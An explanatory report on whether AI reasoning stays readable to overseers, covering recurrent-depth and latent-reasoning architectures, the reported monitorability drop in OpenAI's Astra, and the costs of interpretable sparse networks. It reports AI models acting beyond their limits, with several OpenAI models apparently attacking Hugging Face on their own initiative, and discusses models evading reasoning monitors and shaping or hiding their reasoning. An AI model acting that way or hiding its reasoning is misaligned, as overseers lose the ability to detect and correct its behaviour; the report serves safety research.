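Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe one such method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. It adds a training stage that rewards the model for reasoning that is informative about its output, without using a monitor or labelled examples. They tried it on models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by training them to write less or to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. A developer would pay for this stage once, whereas it would pay for a small model's longer reasoning with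 every answer. The method's weakness is that reasoning can predict an answer very well and still leave out the model's motive for giving it.

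## Recurrent depth: more capability per parameter, less written reasoning

A transformer can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down any longer reasoning. More layers would allow more unwritten steps, but each new layer adds parameters that the developer must train and store. To avoid adding parameters, developers can run the same layers several times before the model writes a token, which researchers call recurrent depth or looping. They can also let the model pass its internal numbers forward in place of written tokens. Both methods leave less written reasoning for a monitor to read.

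### How a model can reason without writing

At each position in a text, a transformer's layers work on a list of numbers called the hidden state. In an ordinary transformer, each layer changes the hidden state once. A looped transformer sends it through some of the layers again:

h ← F(h, x)

Here h is the hidden state, F is the group of reused layers, and x is the original input, which many designs supply again on each pass so that information about it isn't lost. After the last pass, the model outputs a token as usual. *Primers • Looped Transformers* explains that a developer can decide how much computation to use when running the model, instead of fixing it in the design. The extra passes help most with problems that take several steps. In one looped language model, scores on simple science questions stopped improving after fewer passes than scores on school maths problems did.

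*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that changes what a language model takes as its next input. An ordinary model turns its final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and uses it as the next input. With Coconut, the model uses the hidden state itself as the next input, and can do this several times before it returns to writing words.

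Passing on a hidden state instead of a token preserves far more information. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, though a model may use only a small part of that capacity.

Sheffield and colleagues explain that gradients also can't flow backwards through the choice of a token, so training can't directly adjust the output of one pass to suit the next. In Coconut, gradients can flow back from one pass to the previous one, so training may turn the hidden state into whatever most helps the next pass, even if a person couldn't put it into words.

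### What looping does to size, computation and depth

A transformer with a width of 4,096 has about 12 × 4,096², or 201 million, parameters per layer, and uses each one for a multiplication and an addition per token. If the model has 24 layers and loops the middle 12, it does the work of 12 + 12r layers with r passes through the middle. For a text of 100,000 tokens, Sheffield and colleagues' approximation gives a serial depth of 82 steps for each layer's worth of work.

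| Design | Parameters | Operations per token | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, no looping | 4.8 billion | 9.7 billion | 1,970 |
| 48 layers, no looping | 9.7 billion | 19.3 billion | 3,940 |
| 24 layers, 3 passes through the middle | 4.8 billion | 19.3 billion | 3,940 |
| 24 layers, 8 passes through the middle | 4.8 billion | 43.5 billion | 8,860 |

With three passes, the looped model does as much arithmetic as the 48-layer model and has the same effective depth, with half the parameters. It may not be as capable, because the larger model has room to store more knowledge.

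Coconut adds depth much faster. If the 24-layer model feeds its hidden state back 100 times before writing anything, the longest run of computation without written output goes through 101 × 24 = 2,424 layers, or about 199,000 steps.

### The economic case

A smaller model fits on fewer chips. Hashim says looping appeals commercially because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn adds that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the leading models.

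Every extra pass through the loop adds arithmetic, so the lower computing cost per prompt that Kahn reports must come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens. In the example, three passes double the arithmetic per token compared with the same model without looping. If the looped model solves a problem in 400 tokens instead of 1,000, it uses 7,700 billion operations instead of 9,700 billion. If it needs 500 tokens, the saving disappears. Adding loops to a model of a given size therefore cuts a developer's computing cost only if the model writes much less, which leaves less text for a monitor to read.

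The looped model can use less memory than the 48-layer model while writing out just as much reasoning. How much legibility a developer gives up therefore depends on whether it uses looping to shrink the model or to shorten the written reasoning.

### Why developers didn't switch sooner

Training is harder with either design. A looped transformer can still process every position in a text at once, but each pass can start only after the previous one finishes. Coconut loses more of the transformer's speed because the model must finish each hidden state before starting on the next, as in the recurrent networks that transformers replaced.

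Repetition can also make training unstable. If each pass enlarges a small disturbance by 10%, four passes enlarge it by 46%, and 32 passes make it 21 times as large. If each pass shrinks it by 10%, only about 3% remains after 32. The gradients used in training grow or shrink in the same way, so training can diverge or stall, and a few loops are much easier to train than dozens.

Methods based on Coconut also have a capability problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that methods which replace written steps with hidden states do worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters. It proposes looping to close the gap. So far, written reasoning has prevailed over Coconut's approach mainly because it works better, and developers haven't had to choose between lower cost and legibility.

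The growth of reinforcement learning could weaken the case for the ordinary transformer. Its parallel training helps only once the text exists, and in RL the model first has to generate its answers one token at a time. Suppose a recurrent design takes s times as long as a transformer on the parallel part of training, and a transformer spends a share g of its training time generating text. The recurrent design then takes this many times as long overall:

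s(1 − g) + g

If s is 10, the recurrent design takes 9.1 times as long when generation takes 10% of the time, and 2.8 times as long when generation takes 80%.

Recurrent training is still expensive, because the model needs pretraining before RL can do much with it. GRPO also works by making good tokens more likely, and a hidden state computed without randomness has no probability to raise. Developers could add randomness to the hidden states or switch to an optimiser such as evolution strategies, which need only a score for the finished answer.

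### What was reported about Astra, and what OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. It added that the loss of visible thinking was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra, and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more concerned about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

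The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network think tank, gave Kahn a more practical reason for concern. When several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

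Within hours, Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that the model used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same statement. Outsiders can't check the comparison, because OpenAI left the architecture out of GPT-4's technical report. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written soon afterwards, guesses from Pachocki's figure that Astra makes three or four passes. It argues that the news would be much less worrying if further passes barely improved performance, because OpenAI would then have no reason to add them.

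OpenAI released the model within days as GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, confirmed that monitorability had fallen. By then four claims were in circulation, with different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping |
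| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, without a calculation |
| Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models | OpenAI's own tests, in the system card |
| Architecture didn't cause the decline | The opinion of Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers |

In December, draganover was still describing Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

### The system card and Pachocki's essay

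The clearest figures in the system card are for controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning contains. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that saw only its reasoning.

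UK AISI tested how much maths Astra could do without writing anything down. It estimated that Astra could solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes, far longer than the problems any earlier GPT model could manage. The institute warned that it had only a short time for testing, and that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result.

OpenAI wrote in the card that a similar decline in future models would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept a decline beyond some unspecified limit unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

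On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI cared so much about written reasoning. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's values carry over from training to new situations, so developers have to observe it. OpenAI mainly bet on doing this by reading the chain of thought, while rewarding only the outcome of the reasoning. It had even designed its first reasoning product, o1-preview, to hide the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from pressure to look good.

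Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning. Pachocki didn't list looping, but it could contribute to the last cause, since changing the architecture is one way to improve pretraining.

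### How long a task a model can do in its head

Models were getting better at reasoning without writing it down well before Astra. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The models were tested on 43 benchmarks and were not allowed to write any reasoning before they answered.

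For each question, the team estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks it had measured times or ran small trials, and for the rest it used estimates by another language model. It then fitted a curve to each model's success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(log t − log T)))

Here t is the time a person needs to answer a question, b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as t grows, and T is the model's time horizon. When t equals T, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

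For GPT-5.5, T was about three minutes. Across all the models, it doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691). Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question, instead of by human times. On that scale, the horizon doubled every 437 days, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens. If the trend continues, models will be able to do about 7 minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning by 2028 and 25 minutes' worth by 2030.

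When models can write out their reasoning, their horizon on software tasks has doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as when they can't. Most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning, so the gap between what models can do with and without it has widened, which is mildly reassuring.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to plan a long deception. Their estimates are a lower bound, because reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately and better prompting might reveal more ability. On the other hand, some of the questions test factual recall, which needs no reasoning. The results measure the models' capacity for unseen reasoning, which they may not fully use.

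### How much legibility architecture costs

OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026 is the most direct attempt to find what affects monitorability. The researchers, who included Pachocki, used two proxies for it, measuring what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. They linked the first to perplexity and architecture, and the second to RL and model-written training text. They called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

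Better prediction would bring more unwritten reasoning because human text often gives answers without the working. To predict the number after an equals sign, a model has to do the sum before it writes anything. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If he is right, developers can't avoid this cause of unwritten reasoning without giving up their main source of progress. He published OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for pacing development. Limiting how far perplexity can fall would also slow the growth of unwritten reasoning.

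Up to 2026, general improvement probably caused most of the loss of legibility. The time horizon for unwritten tasks grew for years before anyone reported looping in a leading model. Controllability also rose ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, before the reports about Astra. Tomek Korbak, who was first author on the 2025 position paper on readable reasoning and was working at OpenAI when Astra came out, said that controllability had closely followed unwritten ability over several generations of models.

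Astra's own jump is harder to explain this way. GPT-5.5 also came out in 2026, so the two models are at most eight months apart. In that time, the yearly doubling would have raised three minutes to about five, or to about eight at the fastest rate in the confidence interval. UK AISI's estimate for Astra was about 30. Part of the gap may not be real, because the two figures come from different tests and Astra may have seen some of the maths problems before. Korbak also noted that controllability rose during Astra's RL, which had not happened with earlier models. Something besides the usual trend may therefore have changed, but it could have been the training data, the RL or an unusually large improvement in pretraining rather than the architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, found Astra ahead of its predecessor in practically every category.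 It scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A large general improvement is therefore plausible, although this test doesn't isolate unwritten reasoning.

The effects of architecture and perplexity are also hard to separate in principle, because a looped model may predict text better than an ordinary model with as many parameters. Part of the effect of looping would then look like an effect of better prediction. A developer who gave up looping could probably bring perplexity back down with more data or computation, and the model would also regain some of its ability to reason without writing out the steps. Neither OpenAI's summary nor draganover's collection of correlations gives a figure for how much looped and ordinary models would still differ in this ability at equal perplexity.

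Architecture sets the maximum number of steps a model can take without writing them down, and better training lets the model use more of them. The 48-layer model in the example has a serial depth of 3,940 however well it predicts text, so on problems with long chains of dependent steps, gains from better training must eventually reach that limit. Looping raises the limit, and Coconut nearly removes it. Architecture may therefore have caused little of the loss of legibility so far and still determine how much is possible in the future.

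### A limit that can be calculated before training

The main argument for Redwood Research's depth measure is that it can be applied before a developer pays to train a model. It needs only the architecture, the training recipe and the way the developer plans to run the model, whereas tests of monitorability or unwritten ability require a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside those tests, because it can't detect the effects of better prediction.

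Coconut scores very high because its hidden states don't count as readable. Summing the representations of several tokens and feeding the result back in doesn't count either. Each token is an ordinary word, but the model never learned from human text what such a sum means. The measure also covers full-bandwidth transformers, a 2026 design that writes ordinary text while passing hidden states forward along a separate path. Even if a monitor read every word, such a model could carry unwritten reasoning through the whole text.

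By contrast, looping a few times raises the score modestly, just as adding layers would. At equal depth, a looped model gives no more room for hidden reasoning than an ordinary one. But the developer of a looped model may be able to add passes later without storing more parameters, whereas an ordinary model's depth is fixed by its design. The measure therefore has to include the number of passes the developer actually runs.

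The measure can miss skills that one model learns from another. A shallow model trained on text written by a very deep one could pick up skills it would never have learned alone, such as hiding information in ordinary-looking reasoning, while its own score stayed low.

### Whether people could read latent reasoning

Losing the text might matter less if people could read the hidden states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) argue that latent reasoning may be more interpretable than its critics assume. They could often decode the expected solution steps from the hidden states of latent-reasoning models, at least when the models answered correctly. Engels and colleagues could restrict the intermediate states of DiffusionGemma, a larger system, to likely tokens without lowering its scores, which offers some support for this view.

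Both results come from favourable cases. Researchers know roughly what steps to look for in a logic or maths problem, but not in a plan that a model has reason to conceal. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models often reached the same answer without their latent steps, so those steps may have contributed little to the answers. Models that relied on them more might be harder to decode. Because methods like Coconut still do worse than written reasoning in models above a billion parameters, nobody has been able to test whether the reasoning of a latent reasoner as capable as the leading models could still be decoded.

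Pachocki hopes to train monitors that read both a model's internal activity and its text. Bakker and Anwar found that rewarding ordinary models for informative written reasoning made both text monitors and probes of internal activity better at predicting unsafe answers. But their method rewards written reasoning, so it would have much less to reward in a model that had stopped writing its reasoning down.

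## The price of networks built to be interpretable

As models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will depend more on reading the networks themselves. This is very hard with an ordinary network, because engineers can record every number it computes and still not know what most of them mean. Some researchers have therefore tried to build networks that are easier to read, and have measured some of the drawbacks.

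### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Ordinary networks are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero. In a transformer with a width of 4,096, a neuron takes in 4,096 numbers and affects 4,096 others. A person would have to account for all of them to say exactly what the neuron does.

Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a study from Anthropic, mention one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They think the likeliest reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Korean") than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature a combination of neurons. Two neurons can represent three features like this:

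| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When only one feature is present, later layers can easily identify it. When A and B appear together, each looks half as strong, and when all three appear they cancel out. Any one text contains few of the features a network can represent, so this interference is rare and the network gains capacity with little loss. If this explanation is right, making each neuron stand for one thing should reduce capability.

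### Why chips favour dense networks

A network with few connections would be easier to follow, but as Dehghani and colleagues pointed out, removing weights reduces arithmetic much more than it reduces running time on current chips. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, gives a further reason for this. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered weights don't form the regular blocks that tensor cores need. Skipping the zeros on the slower units should be faster than using the tensor cores once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero (60 / 989), but in practice it was faster only below about 1%.

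Chips process zeros more efficiently when they fall in a regular pattern. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), recent Nvidia chips can in theory double their speed if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. But that still leaves up to half the connections, and the pattern no longer lines up when training runs backwards through the network. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers that combined a small dense part with square blocks of weights covering 5% of the weight matrix. With blocks 16 weights wide, these layers ran 1.49 times as fast as a dense layer, and with blocks 64 wide, 2.33 times as fast. Larger blocks run faster, but they connect neurons in groups, which does less to help people understand the network.

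*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) exploits scattered zeros to save computation on the H100. The zeros are the outputs of neurons that are inactive for a given token. But the weights stay dense, so the network has just as many connections to understand.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition with a small change to the function that sets each neuron's output:

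SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax weakens a neuron's output when other neurons in the layer are similarly active. Inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 pass through almost unchanged, while inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 each shrink to 0.25. A feature therefore keeps its strength if it has its own neuron but loses most of it if it is spread over many. In blinded tests, the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest model.

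On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Rescaling the layer's output removed this loss. But rescaling also enlarges the features that the softmax had shrunk, and the team found evidence that some features survived this way in a form even harder to interpret. The team still considered the change worthwhile. The version without rescaling probably gives a better estimate of how much performance is lost by removing superposition, because the rescaled version seems to retain some hidden superposition.

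### Networks with most connections removed

Gao and colleagues went much further and trained transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

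The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, it looked for the smallest circuit, or set of internal parts, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

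Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Because the average falls as the text gets longer, the researchers predicted that a long nested list would make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Safety researchers hope for this kind of benefit, where understanding a mechanism leads to finding a failure.

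Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. Better software could remove some of this computation, because the training runs still multiplied by all the zero weights. But each training step does three matrix multiplications for each weight matrix, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and sparse weights speed up only two of them. The third calculates how every weight should change, including those at zero, because training also selects which weights to keep. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only three times as fast, unless researchers find a way to approximate the third.

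New chips wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues argue that any chip for scattered weights needs extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic than on a chip for dense blocks. Hooker's hardware lottery therefore explains only part of this approach's disadvantage.

### What the penalty means in years

The earlier formula for turning a cost ratio into a delay, ln(k) / ln(g), gives these results:

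| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Delay at 100 times the cost | Delay at 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The estimated delay of three or four years is only indicative, because it rests on the assumption that a sparse model can reach any capability with enough money. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their models interpretable, and the ratio could be much worse at the scale of a commercial model. Even after the delay, the model would cost at least 100 times as much to run as a rival's.

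Sparse training is also neglected, so it may improve more slowly than the formula assumes, but it probably has easy improvements left. The independent replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) used code that trained models about three times as fast as the code OpenAI released. At g = 6, a threefold speedup equals about seven months of progress.

OpenAI's team doesn't expect to train leading models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a special model a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team would like to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns in them that might recur in dense models.

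### Small circuits can mislead

Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the circuits can misrepresent how the model works. One test used a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search for a circuit still found one of about 30 parts that chose the right word more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible version with "he" and "she". There was no reason to expect the model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search had presumably assembled the circuit from unrelated parts.

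Another task used sentences with two names, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other pronoun. The search often found only this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

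Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He also froze the unused parts at zero instead of at their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. But the 16-fold figure depends on a similar search. Under a fairer measure, the circuits in both kinds of model might be larger, and nobody yet knows what the ratio of their sizes would be.

### Language models with named concepts

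Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a cheaper route at the start-up Guide Labs. Their Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in missing tokens. Between the transformer and the output they added a module that divides the score of each possible token into three parts:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

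The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 with human labels. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts on its own, and the remainder holds whatever neither group captures. A developer can see which concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

After Steerling's final training, known and unknown concepts together accounted for 89% of the size of its scores. The unknown concepts have no labels, so the share from concepts that a person had named is smaller. For example, if known concepts contributed 5 points, unknown ones 3 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 8 / 9, or 89%, but named concepts would account for only 5 / 9, or 56%. The final training also increased the overlap between the two groups, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

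Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability needn't cost more as models grow. Their average benchmark scores, in per cent, give a mixed picture:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
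| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and about 26% below it afterwards. But the others had used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, so the table doesn't isolate the module's effect. To measure that, the team trained small models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the loss in performance didn't grow. This is better evidence, but the module has a fixed-size library, so it made up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling. That put the smallest interpretable models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the trend with size look better than it may be. Training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would settle the question.

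The team tried removing the remainder so that the module would explain everything, raising the 89% to 100%, but this hurt capability so much that they kept the remainder. Similarly, the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which force every prediction through a fixed set of concepts often lose accuracy, because the set leaves out information the task needs.

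Steerling's module adds little compute partly because it leaves the transformer underneath as dense as before. Someone can see that a concept such as "medical advice" made a word more likely, but not how the layers below computed that the concept applied. If a model might be deceiving its overseers, that hidden computation could be what they need to see.

### Where readable models cost nothing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long objected to the assumption that making a model interpretable makes it less accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) considers predictions from structured data, such as tables with columns for age and past convictions. On such data, simple models that a person can read are often as accurate as black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to understand.

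Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. The simple model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

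On this account, courts didn't choose the black box for its accuracy. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but it would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone could copy onto a card. So secrecy can make the less readable product more profitable even when it is no better, and Rudin thought only policy could fix this.

Rudin's finding doesn't carry over directly to language models. The columns of a court's table already mean something, but a single token means little until a network has combined it with many others. No one has found a short list of rules that can write a contract or repair a program. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, where the raw input is similarly hard to interpret, though it may still be possible to make those networks partly readable without losing accuracy. The profit motive also differs, because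 a company could publish a full explanation of how a language model works and still sell access to it. A rival would need the weights and the chips to compete.

### Reading ordinary networks after training

If researchers could learn to interpret dense networks after training, developers would not need special architectures. They could use the cheapest design and pay only for the analysis. Much of the research on this uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that represent a model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

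Even that step may be avoidable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons of ordinary language models. If the result holds up, dense networks are more readable than we would expect from neurons that each have several meanings. However, those several meanings can still make a circuit hard to understand, even if it has few neurons. One reader of Drori's essay suspected that recent work on neurons has the same problem with misleading circuits, but hadn't checked.

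*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It tested whether single weights have explanations of their own, using sparse models, a dense model trained on the same simple stories as one of them, and another small dense model as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had such explanations, far more than in the dense models. Training models to be sparse therefore seems to make them interpretable in a way that researchers can't yet achieve after ordinary training, at least in small models.

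Rudin's warning about explanations applies here too. An explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and an overseer may not know which cases those are. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says it remains unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

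Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states at every layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on line endings in code, had a weaker effect. A developer could train such a sparse copy only on examples of one important behaviour, such as deception, and keep serving customers with the dense model. The hundredfold penalty would then apply to a small research project rather than to every answer the company sells.

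## What economics says about redirecting research

Developers have little commercial reason to pay 100 times as much for a network that people can read. A foundation or a government could pay for the research instead, hoping that the safer approach would become cheap enough to spread by itself. Economists have studied whether this strategy works for clean energy and have measured what it costs to move scientists from one subject to another.

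### Directed technical change

In the theory of directed technical change, profit decides which technologies improve. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy with clean and dirty technologies. Each scientist works on whichever promises more profit:

clean profit / dirty profit = (η_c / η_d) · (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) · (L_c / L_d) · (A_c / A_d)

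Here η is a scientist's chance of success, p is the price of what each technology produces, L is the number of workers using it, and A is the quality it has already reached. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how much machines contribute to production. The last two ratios favour the leading technology, because it has the larger market and more past progress to build on. The price ratio favours the lagging technology, because scarce goods sell for more.

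Which side wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty goods. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the price of dirty goods relative to clean ones cuts their relative use by about 3%. When ε is above 1 and the dirty technology starts well ahead, all the scientists work on it and its lead keeps growing. This resembles Arthur's lock-in, but it results from researchers' profits rather than users' choices.

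A government can break this pattern by subsidising the profits from clean research. Once the clean technology has caught up, scientists choose it without the subsidy. Dirty production then stops growing in the long run only if the two technologies are close enough substitutes:

ε ≥ 1 / (1 − α)

If α is 1/3, the threshold is 1.5. Suppose the clean technology improves by 2% a period after the switch. With ε at 3, dirty production eventually shrinks by about 2% a period. With ε at 1.2, it grows by about 0.4% a period, because progress in the clean sector lowers the price of the machines that the dirty sector uses. In that second case, the government would have to intervene permanently.

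Delay makes the switch more expensive. The table applies the paper's formulas with α = 1/3 and ε = 3, assuming either technology improves by 2% a period when all the scientists work on it.

| Lead of the dirty technology | Subsidy needed at first, as a share of profit | Length of the subsidy | Time to match one period's growth without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 154% | about 35 periods | 3 periods |
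| 4 times | 539% | about 70 periods | 6 periods |
| 8 times | 1,511% | about 105 periods | 14 periods |

The last column is the measure Acemoglu and colleagues use for the short-run cost of intervening. It rises with the lead, and faster when the technologies are closer substitutes. Buyers of close substitutes rely mostly on the better one, so improving the other adds little until it has nearly caught up. Close substitution therefore makes a permanent switch both possible and more urgent.

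### How well the theory fits AI

AI researchers build on earlier work with the same approach, and companies gain most from improving what they already sell. Approaches to AI are also often close substitutes. Someone who wants a contract drafted doesn't care whether the model was fine-tuned with GRPO or evolution strategies. According to the theory, a temporary subsidy for a safer approach could therefore have a permanent effect, but few customers would use that approach until it was nearly as good as its competitors.

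The theory fits less well when progress in one approach also helps others. In the main version of the model, improving coal plants doesn't improve solar panels. In AI, better text data can improve any approach that learns from text, so delay would do less harm than the table suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their main results still hold with some sharing, as long as clean research can eventually sustain itself.

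They also assume that the clean technology can keep improving by the same step forever. Solar panels and coal plants both make electricity, but nobody has shown that a weight-sparse network can match a leading language model, however much is spent on it. A subsidy can close a gap that comes from neglect, like the one Drori narrowed by making sparse training about three times as fast as OpenAI's released code, but it can't remove a technical limit.

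Some safety research produces complements to existing AI rather than substitutes for it. A monitor, for example, is useful only alongside a model to watch. When two technologies are complements (ε below 1), the theory predicts that research will go to whichever one lags, because it limits the value of both. This would help monitoring only if customers or regulators refused to accept a model without a monitor. If they accept unmonitored models, a poor monitor doesn't hold back sales, so companies don't have this reason to improve it.

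### Why the same budget does more early

Arthur's model of competing technologies shows the effect of timing on the users' side. Take a market in which every user prefers A to B by 2 points, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. To win the next user for B, a funder must pay slightly more than:

subsidy = 2 + 0.1 · (n_A − n_B)

Each user who accepts adds to B's value, so the next subsidy can be 0.1 points smaller. Eventually users choose B without being paid.

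| A's lead in adopters | Subsidy for the next user | Users to subsidise | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 20 | 21 points |
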